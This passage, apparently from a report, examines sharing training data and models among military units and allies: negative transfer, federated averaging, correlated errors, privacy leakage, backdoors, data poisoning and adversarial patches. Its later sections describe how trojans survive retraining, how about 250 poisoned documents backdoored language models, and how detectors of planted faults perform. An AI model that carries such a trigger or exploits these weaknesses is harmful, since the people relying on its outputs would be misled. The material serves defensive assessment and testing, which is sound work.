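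The aircraft detector in California gives a rough measure of the benefit. A unit in the North could have halved the detector's errors there by adding 879 random northern images, 8% of the northern set, to the southern training data. But Ahamed and colleagues did not report how well a detector trained on those 879 images alone would have done, so nobody can calculate how many labels the southern data saved.

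Sharing also reduces the labelling needed to correct a fault. Suppose ten units use the same detector, and fixing one fault takes 500 labelled images. If each unit fixed it separately, they would label 5,000 images in total. If one unit fixed it and sent the others its new weights, and each of the ten tested the new version on 61 images of its own, they would label 1,110. The tests account for 610 of those images, but without them nobody would know whether a correction made in one place works in the others.

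Project Maven's first deployment shows how much time such a transfer could save. A second unit arriving in the same area with the same kind of drone could have started with the sixth revision of the software and skipped about eight days of corrections. A unit in a different area might have saved much less time.

Evidence from Ukraine about speed is suggestive at best. Three products in combat use is a real result if the ministry's count is correct, but there is no comparison group of companies that had to gather their own data. The ministry argues that private companies could hardly build such a data set themselves, which is plausible because they don't fly thousands of combat missions.

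### Conditions that one unit has not met

Pooling helps most when the parties have worked in different conditions. In California, the two sets of images together contain 68 of the 72 listed combinations. An exchange would give the southern holder eight new combinations and the northern holder only one, so the northern holder would have little reason to agree unless it received something else. Ukraine addresses the same problem by demanding software licences.

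In the satellite study by Al-Emadi and colleagues, training the detector Grounding DINO on images from two other climate zones instead of one recovered more than a third of the accuracy lost in the temperate zone. A force with no images of a temperate theatre could therefore benefit from combining two partners' data, whether the gain comes from the variety of the images or their number.

Vasankari argues, based on six publications on different techniques, that data are both the main constraint on military AI and its greatest opportunity. In a study of sonar images, models failed because the sensor data were poor. In work on reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, a shortage of realistic simulators and operational data made it hard to apply the results outside simulation. His remedies include better pipelines for turning sensor data into training data, corrections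 from operators, common infrastructure and commanders who understand data. He also wants armed forces to treat data as an operational capability in its own right.

Five years earlier, *Synthetic Environments for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML)* (Rao, de Melo and Krim, 2021), from the US Army's research laboratory, had similarly identified a shortage of representative data as the main bottleneck for military applications. The paper considers synthetic data as an alternative that raises fewer procedural obstacles than collecting or sharing real data. In early experiments, a mix of synthetic and real video improved a robot's recognition of human gestures, but the researchers found no general evidence that synthetic data consistently improve performance in the real world. An ally's real images of snow therefore remain more valuable than simulated ones, provided that the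 ally's sensor is similar.

The argument about data is convincing for sonar and for new theatres, but the American effort to recognise Chinese ships showed that quantity alone is not enough. Federated learning would not have fixed the sonar models either if every navy's images were equally poor, because it gives a model access to more data without improving the quality of that data.

### What must travel with a model

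A receiver can check a shared model with much less work if its makers send records with it. OGC asks how much users need to know about where the training data came from, which inputs fall inside or outside the training distribution, and how well the model performs. It recommends attention to such metadata and to consistent naming, so that users can see what is available and suits them. The table gives invented entries for a vehicle detector that an army passes to a navy.

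| Record | Example | What the navy can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data description | 40,000 drone images from two exercises, April to June, one camera type, with the labelling rules | Whether the season, camera and meaning of each label match its own |
| Conditions covered | Number of images for each combination of landscape, hour, weather and vehicle | Set-difference coverage for the planned mission |
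| Test results | 546 of 600 vehicles found, with false alarms per square kilometre and results for each condition | Whether the testers measured what the mission depends on, and on enough images |
| Version history | Version 3.2, fine-tuned from 3.0 after the army relabelled 1,200 images | Whether the test results belong to this version, and which other models may have inherited a fault |

Counts are more useful than percentages alone. A sensitivity of 91% could come from detecting 546 of 600 vehicles or 10 of 11, and the second sample is too small to rely on. The results should also include the conditions in which the model failed, although a supplier may prefer to omit them and an opponent would find them useful.

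Standards help with parts of this task. OGC has a standard for describing training data, and ONNX, an open file format, lets software built with one machine-learning toolkit run a model from another. The company GeoLabs used ONNX in its experiments to export land-cover models from two toolkits. Even if a navy can open a shared model file, it still has to test whether the model works at sea.

The word "validation" can mislead a receiver. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, point out that machine-learning developers use it for the repeated checks they make during training to adjust the training process, while other engineers use it for an independent assessment. A supplier's "validation accuracy" of 95% may therefore have been measured on the images that the developers used to tune the model. Ashmore and colleagues want a verification set produced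 independently of the training data, and evidence from every stage of a model's life, from data collection to deployment. For a borrowed model, the evidence should go back to the model that its makers started from.

### What testers lose without the training data

If a contract withholds the training data, testers lose the same checks that a buyer of a commercial language model does, including transfer distance and set-difference coverage. They also cannot look for labelling mistakes that might explain an error. Developers fine-tuning the model cannot mix in some of the original training data, which is a common way to keep it from forgetting old conditions.

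Freeman, Wach and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems*, propose that access has a measurable value. They hypothesise that testers need fewer samples if they have the model itself, fewer still if they also have its training algorithm and data, and even fewer if they also have the engineering models of the whole system. If so, a defence ministry should buy access rights as long as they cost less than the testing they save. The project laid the groundwork for testing this hypothesis but did not establish it. Its trial problems were deliberately simple, such as telling two football teams apart as "allies" and "enemies" on video, and it began with a ready-made detector whose earlier test history the researchers did not know.

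The proposed method is Bayesian, meaning it combines earlier evidence with new results. In a simple version, testers start with no opinion about a detector's accuracy and want to be 95% sure that it exceeds 90%. Without earlier evidence, they need 28 correct answers in a row. If the supplier reports 100 correct answers in 100 tests elsewhere, and the testers judge each of these to be worth a tenth of a local test, the supplier's results count as ten correct answers and the testers need only 18 more.

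The tenth is a judgement about how closely the supplier's conditions resemble the new ones, and testers can make that judgement much better if they can inspect the supplier's data. If the old conditions were irrelevant, the shorter test would be too lenient. A detector with an accuracy of exactly 90% would get 18 answers right in a row 15% of the time, but 28 in a row only 5% of the time. Testers who know nothing about the supplier's data should give its results no weight and run the full test.

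A contract can give testers some access to the data without giving them a full copy. Testers could inspect the data on the supplier's premises, or the supplier could run the testers' software and return only the counts for each combination of conditions. Such terms matter for Britain because a company that trains a model at Avengers Labs cannot bring the images back for the British defence ministry to examine. Unless the ministry's testers can run their own checks inside the Ukrainian perimeter, they will have to rely on the records that come with the model and on new labelled tests.

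## When sharing lowers accuracy or spreads the same errors

Sharing data and models can do harm even when everyone is honest and nobody has tampered with the files. A detector trained with an ally's images may be less accurate than one trained only on the receiver's own, and an update made for one theatre may make the model perform worse in another. Units that use the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so one unit is less likely to catch another's errors.

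### Negative transfer

Negative transfer is the case in which learning from a source domain makes a model worse in the target domain than learning without it. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, measure it as a gap:

gap = R_T(A(S, T)) − R_T(A(∅, T))

A is the training algorithm, S the source data, T the target data available for training, and R_T the error rate in the target domain. The gap is the target error after training with the source data minus the target error after training without them, so a positive gap means the source data raised the error. Both terms use the same algorithm, because otherwise a tester might blame the source data for a fault in the algorithm.

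Wang and colleagues tested this with photographs of 31 kinds of object. The source images came from Amazon's website and the target images from a single-lens reflex camera. They used half of the target images for training, and only some of those had labels. To make the source data worse, they damaged each source image with probability ε, using noise, rotation or similar changes, and separately gave it a random label with probability ε. Their algorithm learns features that look alike in both domains. The table shows accuracy on the remaining target images.

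| Target training images with labels | Without source | Clean source | Source with ε = 0.3 | Source with ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 50% | 78.6% | 54.8% | 32.3% |
| 30% | about 79% | 80.2% | 73.3% | 51.3% |
| 50% | about 89% | 84.5% | 77.6% | 65.4% |

The clean source raised accuracy by 28 points when few target images had labels, but lowered it by almost 5 points when half of them did, because the model trained without it had become much better. A source can therefore help at the start of an operation but be worth dropping once the unit has labelled more of its own images. With no target labels, even the worst source raised accuracy from about 3% to 13%, but only because the model trained without it was close to guessing.

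Wrong labels probably lowered accuracy more than poor images did. When the researchers distorted the images but kept the labels correct, they found no negative transfer, although they tested only two very similar domains. An ally that labels images by a different rule may therefore be a riskier source than one whose camera takes blurrier images.

Few studies of sensor data report both terms of the gap, but some come close. *M4-SAR* (2025) presents a collection of optical and radar images. A standard detector scored 55.4% mean average precision on the optical images, 48.2% on the radar images, and 47.3% on a simple mixture of the two. If the mixed test was half optical and half radar, separate detectors would have averaged 51.8%, so mixing lowered the score by about 4.5 points. A detector built to combine the two kinds of image reached 61.4%, which suggests that the simple mixture wasted useful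 information. In *Modality-Agnostic Prompt Learning for Multi-Modal Camouflaged Object Detection* (2026), training one model on several sensor types lowered its scores on every benchmark, but by less. The researchers mainly blame the unequal amounts of data, since one sensor type had more than 4,000 training images and another had only 970.

Worldwide data can improve a model by Wang's measure and still leave it less accurate than a simpler model trained only on local data. In *Contrasting local and global modeling with machine learning and satellite data*, Rolf, Gordon and colleagues (2024) mapped tree height in a game reserve in Mozambique. A larger network that started from weights trained on worldwide data and was then fine-tuned locally had a typical error of 1.98 metres. The same network started from random weights had an error of 2.05 metres, so by Wang's measure the worldwide data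 helped slightly. But a small five-layer network trained only on local data had an error of 1.64 metres. A user who tested only the larger network, with and without the worldwide weights, would have kept those weights and ended up with a worse map. Collecting the local data took about a day of drone flights at each of the 24 sites.

Transfer can also fail without doing measurable harm. In *An Integrated Remote Sensing and Machine Learning Framework for Mapping Hazard* (2026), a study of leached metals, models trained on three sites were 73% to 75% accurate at a fourth, about as accurate as always guessing the more common of the two classes would have been.

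Pooling often works, though. Marine-fog detectors in *MFogHub* (2025) consistently did better when they learned from several regions instead of one. *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification* (2025) reports that crop maps can often carry over to new regions without local labels if the source data are varied enough. In *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), training on radar images of vehicles greatly helped models that then learned to recognize other vehicles or aircraft from only five examples per class, but it brought no obvious gain for ships. An army's radar data may therefore help an air force more than a navy.

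### Giving doubtful sources less weight

The usual remedy is to give less weight to source examples that do not resemble the target data. Wang and colleagues train a second network to estimate D, the probability that an image and its label come from the target domain, and weight each source example by D / (1 − D). An example with a D of 0.5 has a weight of 1, and one with a D of 0.2 has a weight of 0.25. Their full method also trains the main network to match image-label pairs across the domains, instead of images alone.

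When half the target training images had labels, the clean source lowered accuracy by almost 5 points without this method and raised it by 4 with it. When 30% had labels and the source was the most damaged one, the method raised accuracy from 51.3% to 80.6%, only a point better than leaving the source out. The weights alone helped less. In a test with ε at 0.7, they raised accuracy from 70.4% to 76.3%, still below the 79.5% the model reached without the source.

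Weighting requires developers to train another network, and they also need labelled target images to recognise conflicting labels. *A Novel Technique for Robust Training of Deep Networks* (2025) proposes a version for remote sensing that weights labels by their source. Training starts with a small set of reliable labels, then adds data from outdated or inaccurate sources, with less weight on the worse ones. A coalition could treat its members' labels this way if the members accepted a ranking of their reliability. Many other techniques exist, and *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) reviews about fifty.

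### Conflicts in federated learning

In federated learning, nobody sees all the data, so labeling conflicts between participants are hard to spot. Suppose one ally labels pickup trucks with mounted guns as military and another labels them as civilian, and such trucks appear in 10% of each ally's images. No single model can match both sets of labels. Federated averaging gives more influence to the ally with more images, so the shared model will probably follow that ally's rule, and the smaller ally will lose up to 10 points of accuracy. Pooling the images would cause the same loss, but someone could then notice the conflict and relabel the trucks.

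Averaging the weights can also make the shared model worse even if the labels agree. For example, a model might have one weight, w. The army's loss is w², which is lowest at w = 0, and the navy's loss is 9(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. The two services have equally many images. The best weight on the pooled data is 0.9, because the navy's loss rises faster as w moves away from its best value. If the services exchange weights after every small training step, they approach 0.9. If each trains until it can improve no further, the army sends back 0 and the navy 1, and the average is 0.5 in every round. The average loss is then 1.25 instead of 0.45. More frequent exchanges reduce this error but add network traffic.

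How much accuracy is lost this way depends on the holders' data, so each coalition has to measure it. The mixed-sensor results suggest that frequent exchange would not remove all of the loss. Even a federated model that matched pooled training perfectly would have the faults of a model trained on the pooled data. The same applies to Vasankari's proposal that armed forces build foundation models together, if their sensors or labelling rules differ.

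Each holder can recover some of the lost accuracy by fine-tuning the shared model on its own images. The benefit depends on how many it has. Suppose a navy's best value for one model weight is 0.2 away from the shared value, and an estimate from 100 of its own images is also typically wrong by 0.2. An equal blend of the two is typically wrong by only 0.14. With 1,000 images, the navy's own estimate is typically wrong by about 0.06, and the shared value makes up only 9% of the best blend. Using the shared value unchanged would then be a clear case of negative transfer. Fine-tuning works somewhat like this blend, because more training moves the model further from the shared values and closer to the navy's own estimates. The navy needs labelled images to choose the amount of training well.

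Another option is to group holders with similar data and train one model for each group. In *MFogHub*'s forecasting tests, models trained on several neighbouring European sea regions did better than models trained on one. But grouping leaves fewer images for each model, gives testers more models to examine, and requires someone to decide which group a new theatre belongs to.

### Forgetting after an update

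Fine-tuning a model for one theatre can make it worse in another, because both use the same weights. If the new training images show only forest, the training loss doesn't penalise errors on desert images. In the example with one weight, fine-tuning the shared model for the navy moves w from 0.5 to 1. The navy's loss falls from 2.25 to zero, but the army's rises from 0.25 to 1. If the developers then send the update to every unit, the army's new version will be worse than its old one.

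A regression test detects this by comparing the old and new versions on the same labelled images from the old domain. Suppose the update turns 5% of the desert answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, a net loss of 3 points. A test on 600 desert images has about an 80% chance of detecting that loss, but it could still miss a drop in accuracy under a rare condition. If 2% of the images show dusk and the update introduces errors on half of those, the overall score falls by only one point, so testers need enough images of each important condition to score it separately.

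The test helps only if failing it can stop a release. Goodman and colleagues' design for ship decks keeps a reserve set of weights beside the set that is still learning. The learning set replaces the reserve only if it meets the safety and performance standards and the reserve either fails them or performs worse. The operators can also require a person to approve each replacement. For a model that serves several theatres, the standards would have to include a minimum score in each. Ashmore and colleagues describe the same rule for machine learning in general, where a model that fails on the verification data goes back to training or data collection.

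Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old images into the new training, if they still have them and are allowed to use them. They can also leave the base model unchanged and give each theatre its own add-on weights. Training for a new theatre then leaves the desert version unchanged, but a unit that moves has to load the weights for its new theatre, and an improvement in one add-on does not carry over to the others.

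### When several detectors miss the same target

Adding detectors may reduce missed targets much less than expected if they make the same errors. Suppose each of three detectors misses 10% of targets. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same target only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they are copies of one model and receive the same images, all three miss it 10% of the time.

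If three detectors each miss about 10% of targets, all three would miss about one target in 1,000 if their errors were independent, and about 100 if the detectors were copies. Real systems lie between these two cases, partly because some targets are hard for any detector. Suppose one target in ten is well hidden, and each detector misses 60% of the hidden targets and 4.4% of the others, which is still about 10% overall. Even if nothing else connects their errors, all three would miss about 22 targets in 1,000.

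Training on the same data makes errors overlap further, so a model retrained with a new seed is a weak backup for the original. Jiang and colleagues found that retrained copies of a classifier usually disagree about as often as each is wrong, or slightly less. If each is wrong on 10% of images and they disagree on 10%, both must be wrong on at least 5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1%.

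*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest direct study, examined multiple-choice questions that two language models had both answered wrongly. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. The study also does not measure how often two models fail on the same question, which is the relevant measure when the error is a missed target.

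On the larger leaderboard, pairs of models with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs from the same company 6.6 points more often. One of Meta's vision-language models and a related text-only model gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often, while being from the same company added only 2 points. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

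A defence ministry that buys models from two suppliers may therefore find that their errors are less independent than it expected, especially if it picks the two best models. Image detectors may behave differently, and the ministry can check by running both models on the same labelled targets and counting the targets that both miss. It should not use one model to grade the other. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

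### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The familiar worry is that an unexpected change will make them all fail together, as a single disease can destroy a field planted with one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing unexpected happens. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm picks the best remaining candidate according to either its own ranking or a more accurate ranking that both can use.

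A military example with invented figures works the same way. A launcher is at one of three sites. Two units take turns in random order, each searching one site, and the second skips the site the first searched. Each unit's own ranking puts the launcher's site first 60% of the time, and a shared model does so 70% of the time. Otherwise, that site is equally likely to be ranked second or third.

| Rankings used | Chance that one of the units finds the launcher |
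|---|---|
| Both use the shared model | 85% |
| Both use their own | 88% |
| One uses each | 91% |

If both units use the shared model and its first choice is wrong, the second unit can only take the second choice on the same list. A separate ranking would give it an independent chance of being right. Yet each unit improves its own chance of finding the launcher by using the shared model, whatever the other does, so units that choose for themselves will both use it and end up with the worst of the three arrangements. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a case exists however accurate the private rankings are, under two conditions that common models of ranking error satisfy. Some shared models do help. At 80% accuracy, the one in this example would find the launcher 90% of the time, more often than two private rankings would.

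*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when each firm chooses its own source of advice, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable total, for any number of firms and sources. In the search example the loss is far smaller, 85% against 91%. The proof requires each source to be at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. A good decoy could break this condition by regularly ranking above the real launcher, and without the condition the loss has no fixed limit.

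### The case for one shared model

A shared model has advantages over several different ones. If three units share a detector that is 93% accurate, and each has 400 labelled images representing the same conditions, they can test it on all 1,200 images, which narrows the margin of error from 2.5 percentage points to 1.4. Any fix to the detector also reaches all three units at once. The units might also be able to build one better detector with the money they would have spent on three.

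Whether this outweighs the risk of common failure depends largely on how many detectors examine each target. In the example with hidden targets, three different detectors watching the same road all miss 2.2% of the vehicles, so a shared model would have to miss no more than 2.2% to match them. If each detector watches a different road, three different detectors that each miss 10% miss as many vehicles on average as three copies of one model with the same miss rate. A shared model that misses 8% is then better on average, although a new type of camouflage could make it fail on all three roads in the same week.

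Deliberate diversity also raises false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless objects and any of the three can raise the alarm, independent detectors would flag 14% of them, while copies would still flag only 5%. Requiring two of the three to agree would cut the independent detectors' false alarms to 0.7% and their misses to 2.8%, but correlated errors would weaken both improvements. Different sensors may be a better source of diversity than different suppliers, since haze that blocks a camera's view has much less effect on radar. But a second sensor costs more than a second model and needs its own training data and tests.

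### Deciding whether to include a source

A receiver with labelled target data can test a source directly by training the same algorithm with and without it and comparing the results on the same held-out target images. *Evaluating the Role of Training Data Origin for Country-Scale Cropland Mapping* (2023) uses this design for farmland in Nigeria. It compares, on a Nigerian test set, training data from Nigeria alone, from Nigeria and its neighbours, and from the whole world. An army could compare its own images, a neighbour's and a worldwide collection as training data in the same way.

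The test images should come from places that do not appear in the training data, because neighbouring images resemble one another. Rolf and colleagues used 12 of their 24 sites for training, six for choosing settings and six for testing, then rotated them so that every site was used for testing once. They also trained each network ten times. For one design that started from random weights, the standard deviation of the error between runs was 0.69 metres, more than the difference between that design and any other network they trained. Comparing one run that uses a source with one that doesn't could therefore easily give the wrong answer about whether the source helps.

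Five possible sources give 32 combinations. Training one model on all five and one with each source left out takes only six models, or 60 with ten runs of each. This shortcut can mislead if two sources have similar images, because removing either one changes little and both seem to add nothing. The receiver should then also try removing both together. If it tries many combinations, it needs to retest the best one on new images, because the highest of many scores is partly luck.

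The result holds only for the receiver that ran the test. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), detectors trained on grayscale collections scored below 0.095, on a scale from 0 to 1, on a collection called LRDDv3, while detectors trained on LRDDv3 did considerably better on the grayscale collections. One ally may therefore benefit from an exchange that harms the other. A source that helps a unit with 100 labelled images may also lower accuracy once the unit has 1,000. The unit should repeat the comparison as it labels more of its own images, and keep a version of the model trained without the source so that it can switch.

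## What a shared model can leak or carry in

An opponent can exploit sharing in two ways. A shared model may reveal secrets about its training data, and a model or data set from elsewhere may contain a planted fault.

### What a model reveals about its training data

An attacker can extract information about a model's training data through careful, repeated queries. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) name two such attacks in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, a paper from the US government's Sandia laboratories. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, and in model inversion, the attacker reconstructs features of the data. Membership inference works because a model usually fits its training examples slightly better than new ones. If a classifier averages 99% confidence on training images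 and 90% on similar new images, very high confidence in one image is weak evidence that the model was trained on it. A model that does equally well on training and new images reveals less about which images it was trained on.

Membership inference requires the opponent to have the record it is testing for. An opponent seldom has another country's secret satellite images, but it does have recordings of its own radars. If a signal classifier appears to have been trained on one of those recordings, the opponent learns that somebody intercepted the signal.

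Language models can also repeat their training text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,800 possibly memorised passages written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that 604 contained text from its training data. GPT-2 learned from public web pages, but a model trained on intelligence reports could repeat names or coordinates in the same way.

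Smith and colleagues don't report how often these attacks succeed. A success rate measured on one model would poorly predict the rate on another, because leakage depends on how closely a model fits its training examples. To know the risk, an owner has to try these attacks on its own model before release.

### Model updates and captured drones

The updates that participants send in federated learning can reveal more than the final weights. In a simple network layer, the change that one image makes to each weight is proportional to the input value that the weight multiplies, so an update from a single image can contain a scaled copy of that input. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) reconstructed training images from updates based on up to eight images. When a navy trains on 3,000 images before sending an update, the images' effects on the weights overlap and are much harder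 to separate. A ship that sent an update after every few images would be more exposed. The coordinator also receives a new update from each participant in every round, while someone with only the final weights sees the combined result.

An opponent who captures a drone can get its model's weights, list of target classes and alarm thresholds. They can then test camouflage against the model as often as they like without the owner noticing. Encryption protects the stored file, but the drone has to decrypt the model to run it, so the protection is only as good as the hardware that hides the key. The drone could erase its model when it loses contact with its operator, but then jamming alone would disable it. Loading only the classes that the mission needs is a more dependable precaution.

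Smith and colleagues also describe model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. An owner that offers predictions over a network can limit and record the queries, but it cannot do this for a model on a captured drone.

### Classified training data and allies

The Decoder, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the Pentagon has discussed letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. At the time of the report, commercial models could process classified data but could not be trained on it. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need security clearance to see it. These plans have only been reported, and they are not a published policy on who may receive the finished weights.

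Executive Order 13526 (2009), the US order on classified information, defines derivative classification to include "generating in new form" information that is already classified. The new material takes the markings of its source. The order does not mention model weights, so officials have to judge whether weights contain the information they were trained on. The cautious answer is to classify the weights at the same level as the data, because a failed attempt to extract a secret does not prove that a better attempt would fail.

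This answer removes much of the advantage of sharing a model instead of images. An ally without clearance for the images could not receive the weights either, and every drone carrying the weights would have to be protected like a secret document. The owner could keep the model on its own servers and send the ally only predictions, but the ally would depend on a network connection. The owner could also train a second version on releasable data. That version might fail in conditions that appear only in the secret images, so the original model's test results would not apply to it.

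### A planted fault that survived retraining

A trojan, or backdoor, is a planted fault that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. A trojan could make it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

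Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, tested whether such a fault survives a move to a new domain. They trained a detector on US road signs, with a yellow square about the size of a sticky note as the trigger. The detector was right on 86.4% of clean images but only 1.3% of images with the square. An honestly trained detector was right on 90.0% of clean images. They then adapted the faulty detector to Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might, by retraining its last three layers on clean Swedish images and leaving the earlier layers unchanged.

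| Swedish detector retrained from | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the yellow square |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US detector | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| US detector with the planted fault | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The square lowered accuracy by 2.5 points in the clean Swedish detector and by 13.3 points in the one retrained from the faulty US version. The US version had failed on nearly every sign with the square, so retraining removed most of the fault, but a substantial part remained. The researchers found groups of units in an earlier layer that responded only to the square, and these still responded to it after retraining. Freezing the earlier layers during retraining reduces the number of labels needed, but it can also preserve a planted fault.

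A stronger version of the attack reduced accuracy to 45.1% on images with the square. It also reduced accuracy on clean images to 68.3%, 4.4 points below the untampered detector. A user without an untampered detector to compare against would probably attribute that loss to the change of country.

### Why an accuracy test misses the fault

On clean Swedish images, the detector with the planted fault scored 2.2 points higher than the one without it. A buyer who chose the more accurate detector on those images would have picked the one with the fault.

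The trigger is absent or extremely rare among the test images. If it appears by chance in one image in 10,000, a test of 1,000 images has only about a 10% chance of including it, and the resulting mistake would look like any other. But during an attack, the opponent decides where the trigger appears and can put it on every vehicle that matters. Labelling more images from the new domain helps only if some of them contain the trigger.

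### How little poisoned data is enough

A person who can add examples to the training data can plant a fault without touching the model. Researchers had assumed that this would require a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, on 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used poisoned documents to train the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

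The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on 260 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of them. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same average length. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

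This is strong evidence for language models of these sizes, but it does not show that 250 images would be enough to poison a vehicle detector. Producing gibberish is also a simple fault. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the fault. How quickly it weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples, and they do not claim to know why.

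Even so, a coalition cannot ignore a suspicious contributor just because it supplied little of the data. Suppose somebody has planted 250 poisoned frames in a pool of 5 million, the size of Ukraine's data set. A reviewer who checked 10,000 random frames would have only a 39% chance of seeing any of them, and would still have to recognise what they saw. Checking who supplied each frame is more practical, because the reviewer can then examine one doubtful contributor's frames instead of sampling the whole pool.

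### How well detection and removal work

IARPA's TrojAI programme began in 2020 and spent several years testing ways to find planted faults in finished models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods.

**Weight analysis** looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast and needs no test images, but it works best on small models and with a reference set of models. In large models, the traces of a fault become too faint to detect.

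**Trigger inversion** searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. It needs much more computing power, but was arguably the more successful method in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

On a set of language models with reliable triggers, some detectors separated faulty models from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. The top four detectors varied widely on models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, and the worst scored about 0.5, equivalent to random guessing. This second set contained only 12 models, so the size of the drop is uncertain. In an earlier test on question-answering models, weaker triggers reduced the median AUROC by less than 0.05. An unreliable trigger may still be useful to an attacker who can show it to a model many times.

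Detectors also raised false alarms on models that nobody had tampered with but that had learned misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An opponent could exploit these "natural trojans", so an alarm can be useful even when nobody planted the fault. But an alarm alone does not prove that the ally who supplied the model sabotaged it.

Detection methods that worked on one type of model often failed on another, and detectors tended to overfit to the examples the programme supplied. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. The programme tested no language models above about seven billion parameters, which leaves out most of those that armed forces buy. Reese and colleagues consider the older detection methods obsolete for today's largest models because these have too many possible text triggers to search.

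Removing a fault is also an unsolved problem. Developers can retrain a model, delete some of its units or train a new model to imitate it. These methods often weaken the trigger, but none guarantees that it is gone. If the owner has clean training data and enough computing power, training a new model from scratch is safer than repairing a suspect one, but it loses most of the savings from sharing.

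### Inputs that fool related models

An opponent may be able to make a model fail without planting a fault in it. An adversarial input is one altered to make a model give a wrong answer, and an input designed to fool one model often fools others. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, measured this in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They used an image classifier with 73% accuracy and varied how much information the simulated attacker had.

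| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| The training data and the network design | 10% |
| The network design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Keeping the model secret helped, but an attacker without access to it still reduced accuracy by 55 points using a substitute model. Access to the model through a captured drone would have reduced accuracy by only another 10 points in this test. However, the classifier was simple, and the attacker could alter every pixel of an image, which would normally require access to the owner's computers.

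The researchers also tried a physical attack, with printed patches on and around a Jeep filmed by a drone. In digital tests, the patches had reduced detection almost to zero for all three detectors. In the field, they interfered with detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The attacker had full knowledge of the detectors in these tests. At the distances from which large surveillance aircraft operate, a patch might have to be the size of a football field.

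Simpler tricks were sometimes more effective than sophisticated attacks. A system that identified speakers by their voices was right 82% of the time on unaltered recordings and 70% under a sophisticated attack, but only 32% when the researchers reduced the recordings' sampling rate. On radar images, simulated metal reflectors lowered a vehicle detector's score from 57% to 32%, and retraining brought it back to 56%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects threaten military systems less than academic research implies.

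That conclusion is reasonable for aircraft at long range, but less reassuring for small drones that search below 100 feet. The study also left out decoys. According to the study, if a patch worked on 99% of video frames, the detector would still find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds. This is too optimistic because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the detector might miss the vehicle for a long stretch and then find it several times in a row.

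RAND recommends keeping weights and training data secret, and combining several sensors, since a printed pattern does not fool radar. It also tested keeping spare models in reserve in case one is stolen. Three models, each trained on a third of the data, were 10% to 12% accurate against an attacker with no access to them, while one model trained on all the data was 18% accurate. A stolen model was 8% accurate under attack, so the spares were only slightly better, and keeping them makes sense only if theft is likely.

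### Signed and traceable models

The easiest defence is to protect the model file with a hash or a digital signature. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and a digital signature lets a receiver check both that the file is unchanged and who signed it. These checks guard against somebody swapping the model on its way to a unit, one of the dangers that Smith and colleagues list, but only if receivers carry them out. When Gu and colleagues examined a popular public collection of models in 2017, 22 entries had no hash. One widely used model had a hash that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on the model mentioned this.

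To use signatures, allies must issue keys, protect them and cancel stolen ones, and units need a way to check signatures without a network connection. A signature cannot show that the signer trained the model honestly or knew that its data were clean. To assess that, receivers need the data description and version history that should accompany every model.

### Differential privacy

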